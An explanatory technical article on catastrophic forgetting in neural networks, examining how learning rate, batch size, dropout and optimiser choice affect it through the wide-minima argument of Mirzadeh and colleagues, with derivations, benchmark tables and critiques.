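# How learning rate, batch size, dropout and choice of optimiser affect catastrophic forgetting in neural networks

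## What are catastrophic forgetting, wide minima and training regimes?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks that comes from training a neural network on later ones. For example, a network trained to read handwritten digits and then trained only on photographs of animals may do little better than guess when tested on digits again. Research on the problem dates from the late 1980s. McCloskey and Cohen taught a network addition sums involving the number one, trained it on other sums, and found that it forgot the first set abruptly rather than gradually. Ratcliff found much the same in networks of various sizes and types. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) credits these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts learning tasks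 in sequence without forgetting among the major unresolved challenges.

Most proposed remedies for catastrophic forgetting add mechanisms to the learning algorithm. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, instead studied how much forgetting depends on ordinary settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They argued that the right settings reduce forgetting by leading training to wide minima, which are solutions where the error rises only slowly as the weights change.

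### A two-task example

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, w. Its loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are, is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1, where A's loss is zero. Training on B then moves w to 3, which raises A's loss to 4, because B's loss has no term that keeps w near 1 and A's data are no longer used.

Training on both tasks at once would settle at w = 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real network does much better because it has many weights to share between the tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, note that forgetting does not occur when training interleaves the data of all the tasks. When they trained a network on digit-reading tasks in sequence with plain gradient descent, it forgot the first task, and the forgetting grew with further training and with each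 added task.

The toy is misleading in that its weight ends at 3 wherever it starts. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, make the same point about any learner with a convex loss, meaning roughly a loss shaped like a single bowl. Such a learner forgets the first task completely, except where the two tasks happen to be similar. A large network has many combinations of weights that solve task B about equally well, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that one of them probably lies close to the old solution for A. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves, so the training settings can affect how much the network forgets.

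Catastrophic forgetting arises from the stability-plasticity dilemma, a term that *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to Carpenter and Grossberg in 1987. A network needs plasticity to learn new tasks and stability to retain old ones, and the same weights must provide both. Giving each task its own weights would prevent interference, as *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) points out, but the tasks could not share useful features. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) places catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and "entrenchment" at the other, where early learning is so firmly fixed in the weights that the network can barely learn anything new.

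Loss of plasticity is the current term for a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after long training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting and warns against confusing stability with immutability. A network with frozen weights forgets nothing but also learns nothing, so a low forgetting score means little unless we also know how well the network learned the new tasks.

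### The settings of ordinary training

Training starts from some set of weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(w)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, B is the batch of examples used at that step, and η is the learning rate. In the toy example above, a weight at 0 has a gradient of −2 on task A, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.4 moves it to 0.8. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate over time, which is called learning-rate decay. They may do this within a task, between tasks, or at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model trains on general text. The effect on forgetting may differ between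 these cases.

Batch size is the number of examples in B. Averaging the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be exact but slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random sample, which adds noise. Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the noise. Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass through the data. One pass through 60,000 examples takes 6,000 steps at a batch size of 10, but only about 235 at a batch size of 256. Comparing two batch sizes over the same number of passes therefore changes both the noise and the number of steps.

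With momentum, each SGD step combines the current gradient with a decaying sum of earlier ones, so the weights move faster in directions where the gradients keep agreeing. At the usual setting of 0.9, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as long as in plain SGD.

Adam, the default optimiser in many deep-learning projects, also gives each weight its own step size. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, describe it as roughly a combination of momentum and RMSProp, an earlier optimiser that scales each weight's step without using momentum.

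Dropout and weight decay are forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network trains on an example. Goodfellow and colleagues dropped hidden units with probability 0.5 and input units with probability 0.2, which were already standard values. At test time every unit is active, and the weights are scaled down to compensate. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight drifts towards zero unless the data keep pushing it away. With plain SGD, this amounts to adding an L2 penalty, which is a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

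A training regime is a combination of learning rate, batch size, dropout and optimiser. Mirzadeh and colleagues use "stable regime" for training with dropout, small batches and a learning rate that starts high and then decays, and "plastic regime" for training without these. The names describe both the settings and the results the researchers expected from them.

### The loss surface and sharpness

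Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. This is the loss surface, and training walks downhill on it. With one weight, the ground near a minimum w* looks like a parabola:

$$L(w) = L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,(w - w^*)^2$$

h is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature. Moving a distance d away from the minimum raises the loss by ½hd², so a move of 0.5 raises it by 0.25 when h = 2 and by 25 when h = 200. The two parabolas can have the same lowest point, so you can't distinguish them by the loss at the end of training.

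A network's loss has a curvature in every direction in which the weights can move. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. A minimum with low sharpness is called wide, or flat. Training on a new task moves the weights away from the old task's minimum, which should increase the old task's loss less if that minimum is wide.

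Sharpness measures curvature only in the steepest direction. A two-weight network with eigenvalues of 200 and 2 has a sharpness of 200, but moving along the gentler direction raises the loss a hundredth as much as moving the same distance along the steeper one. Large networks have a similar imbalance. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found that even at their sharp minima the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the whole space. The parabola is also only an approximation, and a bad one if the weights move far.

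### Where the idea of flat minima came from

The idea of wide, or flat, minima is much older than its use against forgetting. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and developed it at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They wanted networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on examples outside the training set. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region need little precision. If any value between 0.5 and 0.6 works, one digit is enough to specify the weight, whereas a sharp minimum might require 0.5371. Fewer digits make the network's description simpler, and by the minimum description length principle a simpler network should generalise better.

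Keskar and colleagues revived the idea for deep learning. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches holding a tenth of the training data. Training accuracy was usually close, but the large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they measured sharpness by searching for the worst loss in a small box around each solution. By this measure, the large-batch solutions were sharper by one to two orders of magnitude. They attributed the difference to the noise in small-batch training, which pushes the weights out of narrow minima where large-batch training would leave them.

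Others soon disputed the role of batch size. Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the generalisation gap to large batches allowing fewer updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adapting the number of updates can close the gap completely. None of this work examined forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues borrow the notion of width and the techniques for increasing it, but their hypothesis could hold even if wide minima did not generalise better.

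### Measuring forgetting

Most of the experiments use two numbers, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, set out together. Write a with subscripts i and j for the accuracy on task j just after the network finishes training on task i. After T tasks, average accuracy is the mean over all of them:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

Average forgetting takes each task except the last and subtracts its final accuracy from the best accuracy it ever had before the last task:

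$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T}\, a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.62 + 0.85 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.81. Accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.62 on task 1, a drop of 0.33, and from 0.94 to 0.85 on task 2, a drop of 0.09. Average forgetting is the mean of these two drops, 0.21.

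Suppose another network reaches 0.70 accuracy on each of the three tasks and keeps it, so its forgetting is zero and its average accuracy is 0.70. Judged on forgetting alone, it is much better than the first network, but it is less accurate on two of the tasks and only 0.08 more accurate on task 1. Comparing the networks therefore requires both forgetting and average accuracy.

These measures are still in use. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same forgetting formula, with a different performance score in place of accuracy, and defines stability as one minus the result. However, these measures cover only what the network retains. Ashley and colleagues also consider relearning, which is how much faster a network masters the old task the second time. A network can retain little of a task yet relearn it quickly.

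### The benchmarks and the rival methods

Three sets of tasks recur, all built from standard image collections. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In Permuted MNIST, each task has its own random pixel order, which is applied to every image. The shuffled images look like static to a person, but every task is equally hard for a simple network that ignores pixel layout. In Rotated MNIST, each task turns all its digits by one fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so tasks with similar angles have a good deal in common.

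Split CIFAR-100 divides a collection of small photographs in 100 categories into 20 tasks of five categories each. Networks for this benchmark normally have a separate output layer for each task, and each test image is labelled with its task. Random guessing therefore gives an accuracy of 0.20, compared with 0.10 on the MNIST tasks.

The number of passes through the data also affects forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained an ordinary network on 20 Rotated MNIST tasks. With one pass per task, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.08 from its level just after training on them. With five passes, it fell by 0.40. Results from experiments with different numbers of passes are therefore hard to compare, even when the learning rate and batch size are the same.

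Mirzadeh and colleagues compared their regime with three methods designed to prevent forgetting:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, ties each weight to its old value with a penalty that acts like a spring, stiffer for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.
- A-GEM keeps some old examples and, whenever a training step would raise the average loss on them, removes the part of the step that conflicts.
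- Experience replay, or simply replay, also keeps old examples but mixes them into the training batches alongside the new ones.

These methods are strong alternatives. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the EWC experiments on Permuted and Rotated MNIST and confirmed that EWC causes far less forgetting than plain SGD, though it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. Replay is the crudest of the three methods and often the best. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, found that replay with a single stored example per category beat EWC on Split CIFAR-100 by about 15 percentage points of average accuracy, and A-GEM by 1.7. But replay and A-GEM both require storage for old data and permission to keep it, while changing the learning rate does not.

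## Why should a wide minimum be forgotten less?

The argument for wide minima rests on one inequality, which Mirzadeh and colleagues derive for two tasks learned one after the other. It gives an upper bound on how much the first task's loss can rise while the network learns the second. The bound depends on how sharp the first minimum is and how far the weights move away from it.

### Deriving the bound

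Let w₁ be the weights at the end of task 1, w₂ the weights at the end of task 2, and L₁ the loss on task 1. The displacement is Δw = w₂ − w₁. In this derivation, forgetting means the rise in loss, F₁ = L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁), whereas benchmarks usually report the fall in accuracy.

A Taylor expansion estimates the loss at w₂ from the slope and curvature at w₁:

$$L_1(w_2) \approx L_1(w_1) + \Delta w^\top \nabla L_1(w_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w$$

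H is the Hessian of L₁ at w₁. If training on task 1 has converged, the gradient there is close to zero and the middle term vanishes. That leaves

$$F_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w$$

which is the one-weight formula ½hd² extended to many weights. To see what it involves, split the displacement into its components along the Hessian's eigenvectors. If cᵢ is the component along eigenvector i, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction, then the rise in loss is half the sum of all the λᵢcᵢ². At a minimum, none of the curvatures is negative. Replacing each of them with the largest, λ, can therefore only increase the sum, and the squared components add up to the squared length of the displacement:

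$$F_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

Halving the sharpness halves the bound on forgetting, while halving the distance the weights move cuts it to a quarter. A setting that widens the minimum but moves the weights further may therefore increase forgetting overall. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect a high learning rate to do both, so they recommend starting with a high rate and lowering it for later tasks.

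The old task's loss depends only on where the weights end up, so the formula applies however they reached w₂. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses this to compare ordinary training with methods that estimate the gradient by trying out small changes to the weights. The comparison reduces to how sharply the old task's loss curves along each method's displacement.

### The same distance can cost much or little

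The earlier two-weight network has curvatures of 200 and 2, and we assume the steeper direction lies along the first weight. The three displacements below all have length 0.1.

| Displacement | Rise in loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The bound is exact when the weights move along the steepest direction, but a hundred times too high when they move along the gentle one.

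Now compare a second network with a curvature of 20 in both directions. It is ten times less sharp, and any displacement of length 0.1 raises its loss by 0.1. If task 2 happens to push the weights in the direction (0, 0.1), the wider minimum loses ten times as much as the sharp one. Sharpness settles which network has the lower ceiling, but you need to know the direction of travel to tell which one will forget less. (Rescaling a network's weights can also change its sharpness without changing its outputs, which makes comparisons between networks harder still.)

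### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation requires that training on task 1 has converged and that the loss stays roughly quadratic from w₁ to w₂. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that over a large displacement the approximation "can be arbitrarily bad". They argue that networks with many more weights than they need have an almost convex loss in a reasonable neighbourhood of each minimum. That may well be true, but ordinary training may leave that neighbourhood.

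Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, checked this on five Rotated MNIST tasks. They trained a network at two learning rates and compared the predicted rise in loss with the actual rise. The network was small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian.

| Learning rate | Average displacement | Actual rise in loss | Error of the full expansion | Error of the curvature term alone |
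|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 8.19 | 2.26 | 1.55 | 1.49 |

At the higher learning rate, which is the more realistic of the two, the prediction was off by about two-thirds of the actual forgetting. At the lower rate the full expansion did better, but dropping the gradient term, as the bound does, nearly doubled its error. This is probably because the steps were too small for the network to reach a minimum. Each assumption seems to fail at the learning rate where the other is most likely to hold, because small steps keep the weights close to their starting point but may not converge, while larger steps converge but move the weights too far. Standard deviations across tasks and runs were almost as large as the averages, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

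The same researchers also moved trained networks set distances away from their minima, along either the steepest directions or random ones. Near the minimum, the steep directions raised the loss far more than the random ones. Beyond a certain radius, the difference disappeared and the curvature at the minimum no longer predicted the loss. This radius was larger for larger networks, which mildly supports the theory.

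### Why the whole spectrum matters

With two weights, most displacements have a sizeable component along the steep direction, but in a large network a random displacement usually has only a small component along the steep directions. Suppose a network has 100,000 weights, and its loss has a curvature of 10 in 60 directions and zero in all the others. For a displacement of length 1, the bound on the increase in loss is 5. But a random displacement has on average only 0.06% of its squared length in the 60 steep directions, so it raises the loss by about 0.003.

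Mirzadeh and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They suggest treating the displacement as random with respect to the first task's eigenvectors, since a different task produced it. If d is the number of weights, the expected forgetting is then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{2d}\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. On this view the average curvature matters and the largest eigenvalue has no special role. They keep λ anyway, on the understanding that their training regime lowers the whole spectrum. They do have some evidence for that, since the twenty largest eigenvalues were much smaller under the stable regime, but their network had about 90,000 of them. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted for this reason that the hypothesis would carry over to high-dimensional problems.

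The displacement is far from random. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and measured how the first updates on the next task aligned with the old task's Hessian. Nearly 10% of the update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. In the invented network above, that would raise the loss by 0.5, which is a tenth of the bound but more than a hundred times the random estimate of 0.003.

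They add the missing factor to the formula:

$$F_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{d}$$

Here α measures alignment. It equals 1 for a random displacement, and was around a thousand in the experiments. Similarity between the tasks can't fully explain this, because the alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

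Peng and colleagues argue that training on the old task leaves each layer's weight matrix dominated by a few directions. On either task, signals pass forwards and gradients pass backwards through these matrices, so the old task's steep directions and the new task's gradients concentrate in the same small subspace, where they can easily line up. A single-layer network has no other layers to cause this, and the strong alignment appeared only in networks with two or more layers. They prove this explanation only for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and only for the first step on the new task. Their curvature formula also tracked the early rise in loss better than later changes, to which higher-order terms also contributed.

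This supports the original bound fairly well, because it means the largest eigenvalues matter much more than the random-displacement argument suggests. However, it also means that two training regimes with the same sharpness and displacement could differ in forgetting because they differ in alignment.

If most forgetting comes from the weights moving along the steep directions, limiting that movement should help. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this by removing from each update its components along the steepest directions for earlier tasks. On Split CIFAR-100, a ResNet (a standard image network) lost an average of 0.29 in accuracy with ordinary SGD, 0.22 when they protected ten directions per task, and 0.16 when they protected twenty. Even twenty is a tiny number of directions for a network of this size. However, they used a low learning rate to keep the approximation valid. On Rotated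 MNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, the method did little better than plain SGD, as you would expect if the weights had left the region where the old Hessian was accurate. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) uses the same second-order reasoning to derive a method of fine-tuning language models that protects high-curvature directions.

### Does a wide second minimum shorten the displacement?

Training on task 2 determines how far the weights move. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that a wide minimum also reduces this distance, so that widening every minimum reduces both factors in the bound.

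One concerns where training stops. It usually ends near a minimum and not exactly at it, for example once the loss is within some small amount ε of its lowest value. With a single weight and a curvature of λ₂ on task 2, training can stop at a distance x from the minimum as soon as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 x^2 \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{or}\quad x \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_2}$$

When the minimum is wider, the weights can stop moving sooner and stay closer to the old solution. The corresponding line in the appendix to the preprint by Mirzadeh and colleagues should read this way too.

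A wider minimum for task 2 does reduce how far the weight moves, but the effect is small. In the one-weight example, where the minima are at 1 and 3, task 2 has a curvature of 2. If ε is 0.01, training stops at 2.90. With a curvature of 200, it would stop at 2.99. A hundredfold reduction in curvature therefore shortens the distance moved by less than 5%.

With more weights, the argument mostly falls apart. The appendix proves only a lower bound: the displacement is at least the distance between the two minima minus x. A wide minimum reduces this lower bound, which allows a shorter displacement but doesn't guarantee one. There is also a problem with the eigenvalue. With many weights, the stopping rule limits the total rise in loss, and the weights can be furthest from the minimum along the flattest direction. The limit on x therefore depends on the smallest eigenvalue, not the largest:

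$$\lVert x \rVert \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_{\min}}$$

Most of a trained network's eigenvalues lie near zero, so this limit is usually too large for the lower bound on displacement to be useful. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens as training on task 2 gets closer to the minimum. One reviewer took it as a case for early stopping, which seems to be the better conclusion.

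Their other reason is the observation that wide minima tended to have smaller weights. Two solutions close to zero must be fairly close to each other, which puts an upper limit on the displacement. But this doesn't show that the width is responsible. As they point out, dropout also pushes the weights towards zero, and lowering the learning rate shortens the steps directly. The stable regime could easily reduce displacement even if the shape of the second minimum had no effect.

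### The two-by-two experiment

To separate the two factors, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on two Permuted MNIST tasks, using each combination of the stable and plastic regimes. They report forgetting, sharpness after task 1 and displacement. The last column below multiplies out their figures, with rounding.

| Task 1 | Task 2 | Forgetting | Sharpness λ | Displacement ‖Δw‖ | ½λ‖Δw‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
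| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.2 | 74 | 6,000 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.2 | 176 | 34,000 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.7 | 74 | 21,000 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.7 | 176 | 120,000 |

The regime on task 1 affected forgetting more than the regime on task 2. Switching task 1 from stable to plastic added 10.8 to forgetting when task 2 was stable and 14.6 when task 2 was plastic. Switching task 2 added 3.2 or 6.9. These differences are large compared with the standard deviations between runs, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that how a network learns a task affects how well it later retains it.

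However, the bound ranks the two mixed cases in the wrong order. It is 34,000 for stable then plastic and 21,000 for plastic then stable, but the network forgot far less with stable then plastic.

The bound is only an upper limit, so actual forgetting can be well below it. The plastic regime on task 2 may have moved the weights a long way, but mostly in directions where the task 1 loss was flat. The stable regime on task 1 may also have flattened many directions besides the steepest, which would not show up in λ because it measures curvature only in the steepest direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect dropout to have roughly this effect, by creating redundant features and so increasing the number of small eigenvalues.

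The ranking may be wrong simply because the displacement column contains squared distances. If the weights moved a distance of 176, each of the network's roughly 90,000 weights changed by about 0.6 on average. That is implausible, because weights in this kind of network typically start out at a few hundredths. If 176 is the squared distance, the average change is about 0.04, which is much more believable. The bound then comes to about 81, 194, 285 and 678, which matches the ranking of the forgetting. The mislabelling is a guess, but it seems more likely than not, so the wrong ranking is only weak evidence against the theory.

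The size of the bound is hard to check in either case, because the forgetting column is probably in percentage points of accuracy. The table uses the symbol F₁, which stands for a rise in loss, but a rise of 19 would require the network to be wrong with extraordinary confidence, since guessing evenly among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same, if the network still classifies an image correctly but with less confidence. A reviewer complained that the paper used "forgetting" for both quantities, and the published version includes a note that the two definitions differ.

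### Does sharpness predict forgetting?

Mirzadeh and colleagues also compared λ‖Δw‖² with forgetting across many networks on Rotated and Permuted MNIST, varying dropout, initial learning rate, learning-rate decay, batch size and random seed. All the networks reached roughly 90% accuracy on task 2, so the ones that forgot little had still learned the new task. The paper reports a "high correlation" but gives no coefficient. Even a very high correlation would leave the role of width unclear, because the product includes the squared displacement. Networks whose weights moved less would presumably forget less, and this alone could produce much of the correlation.

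A later paper, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024), looked at sharpness by itself. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 2 on one of six tasks and then on another. Three of the tasks tested reasoning or knowledge, and three concerned safety, such as recognising toxic statements. The model forgot less of the first task when training on it had ended in a wider minimum, and sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.85).

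That relationship is strong, but it rests on a handful of tasks that differ in much more than sharpness. The safety task that the model retained best was also the only one of the six that required free-form replies rather than a fixed set of answers. The second task also mattered a lot. After learning to recognise toxic statements, the model lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on them when it was next trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 38 points when it was instead trained on the set's successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0. The first stage of training was the same in both cases, so the sharpness of the first minimum can't explain the difference.

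In *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) taught a small network to sort striped patterns by the spacing of the stripes, and then trained it on one of 30 variations of the task. Since the first task was always the same, they assumed the sharpness of its minimum was constant. Yet the loss on the first task after the second round of training ranged from 0.063, which is hardly any forgetting, to 1.891. Only 12 of the 30 variations raised the loss by more than 0.2, their threshold for catastrophic forgetting.

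The results are compatible with the formula F₁ ≈ ½ΔwᵀHΔw, because the displacement Δw can vary even when H is fixed. But they count against treating the width of the old minimum as the main cause of forgetting. Bell and Lawrence found a good predictor of forgetting in the new task's gradient. They computed this gradient at the old solution, before training on the new task began, and recorded its largest component. In an experiment where both tasks varied, this number had a correlation of 0.87 with the rise in the old task's loss. The correlation was 0.83 for pairs of MNIST digits and 0.67 for a ResNet trained on pairs of photograph categories. The largest component of the old task's gradient had almost no correlation with forgetting in any of the three experiments.

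## How much did the 2020 recipe reduce forgetting?

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the stable regime with "naive SGD", their name for SGD without the recipe, on three benchmarks. The recipe cut average forgetting by about three-quarters or more on each. On Split CIFAR-100, forgetting fell from 0.31 to 0.08 and average accuracy rose from 40.4% to 59.9%, with no stored examples and no added penalty. Part of the reduction came about because the network learned new tasks less well, and the rival methods received much less tuning.

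### The recipe

Stable SGD works like this:

1. Start with random weights and a learning rate of about 0.1.
2. Train on the first task with SGD, using small batches and dropout.
3. When the task ends, multiply the learning rate by a fixed factor, such as 0.8.
4. Train the same network on the next task at the lower rate, then return to step 3.

With an initial rate η₁ and a factor γ, the learning rate on task k is

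$$\eta_k = \eta_1\,\gamma^{\,k-1}$$

If the learning rate starts at 0.1 and is multiplied by 0.8 after each task, it is 0.08 on the second task, 0.041 on the fifth and 0.014 on the twentieth. It stays constant within each task.

Those two values are only an example. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the settings below for each experiment by trying many combinations.

| Experiment | Regime | Initial rate | Factor per task | Batch size | Dropout |
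|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Rotated MNIST tasks | Stable | 0.25 | 0.4 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 5 Rotated MNIST tasks | Naive | 0.05 | 1 | 256 | 0 |
| 20 MNIST tasks | Stable | 0.1 | 0.55 | 10 or 64 | 0.25 |
| 20 MNIST tasks | Naive | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 Split CIFAR-100 tasks | Stable | 0.15 | 0.85 | 10 or 64 | 0.1 |
| 20 Split CIFAR-100 tasks | Naive | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A factor of 1 means the learning rate never changes. Naive SGD already used batches of 10 in the 20-task experiments, so smaller batches can't explain the stable regime's advantage there. The gain must come from dropout, the learning rate, or both.

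### Five tasks

In the first experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each on five Permuted MNIST tasks or five Rotated MNIST tasks, with five passes through the data per task. After each task they recorded the accuracy on every task, the twenty largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, and how far the weights had moved from each earlier solution.

The stable networks did better on all three measures. They kept more of their accuracy on old tasks, had much smaller eigenvalues, and stayed closer to their earlier solutions. They moved less even though, with the settings in the table above, a stable network makes 18,750 updates per task and a naive one makes about 1,175.

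The plots must show squared distances. Their values run into the hundreds, but the same networks' weight vectors had lengths of only about 15 to 25, and two vectors that short can't be more than 50 apart. So the displacement column in the two-by-two experiment very likely shows squared distances too.

They also compared stable SGD with orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which adjusts each update so that it changes the network's outputs on old tasks as little as possible. They took the OGD figures from the paper that introduced it, which used the same setup. These are the accuracies after training on all five tasks, in per cent:

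| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, OGD | 75.6 | 86.6 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| Rotated MNIST, stable SGD | 91.5 | 92.1 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| Permuted MNIST, OGD | 79.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Permuted MNIST, stable SGD | 94.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 91.4 |

Stable SGD was about 15 percentage points better on the first task and slightly worse on the last, which looks like a very good tradeoff for a sequence of five tasks.

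### Twenty tasks

The second experiment was harder, with 20 tasks and only one pass through the data for each. The MNIST networks had 256 units per hidden layer, and the Split CIFAR-100 network was a slimmed-down ResNet. A-GEM and replay could store one example per category per task. Multi-task training learns all the tasks together, which gives a rough upper bound. Each cell below gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by average forgetting. The figures are means over five random seeds.

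| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive SGD | 44.4 / 0.53 | 46.3 / 0.52 | 40.4 / 0.31 |
| EWC | 70.7 / 0.23 | 48.5 / 0.48 | 42.7 / 0.28 |
| A-GEM | 65.7 / 0.29 | 55.3 / 0.42 | 50.7 / 0.19 |
| Replay | 72.4 / 0.16 | 69.2 / 0.21 | 46.9 / 0.21 |
| Stable SGD | 80.1 / 0.09 | 70.8 / 0.10 | 59.9 / 0.08 |
| Multi-task training | 86.5 / 0 | 87.3 / 0 | 64.8 / 0 |

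Stable SGD closed 85% of the accuracy gap between naive SGD and multi-task training on Permuted MNIST, 80% on Split CIFAR-100 and 60% on Rotated MNIST. Seed-to-seed variation was far too small to explain these gains. Its 1.6-point lead over replay on Rotated MNIST is much less certain, because the standard deviations are about one point.

One pass per task is unusually short for Split CIFAR-100, and a reviewer objected that other researchers commonly use 70 to 250 passes. Mirzadeh and colleagues responded by adding longer runs. With five passes, Stable SGD's accuracy rose to 64.9% and its forgetting rose from 0.08 to 0.13. With ten, accuracy was 69.7% and forgetting was 0.12. So the recipe still worked with somewhat longer training, though ten passes is still far fewer than usual. They also reported a preliminary result on CORe50, an object-recognition benchmark, where the recipe raised a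 ResNet's average accuracy from 53.9% to 65.5%.

### What it cost on the new tasks

The results table doesn't list accuracy on each task just after training, but we can work out something close to it. Average forgetting counts the drop from each task's best accuracy, so adding it back to the final average gives the average best accuracy. For T tasks this is

$$\text{average best accuracy} = A_T + \frac{T-1}{T}\,F$$

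| | Naive SGD | Stable SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 95% | 89% |
| Rotated MNIST | 96% | 80% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 70% | 68% |

With the recipe, the loss of accuracy on the current task was small in Split CIFAR-100 but severe in Rotated MNIST, where it accounts for more than a third of the reduction in forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe this loss as "relatively small", but they were discussing five tasks, and the description doesn't fit Rotated MNIST with 20 tasks.

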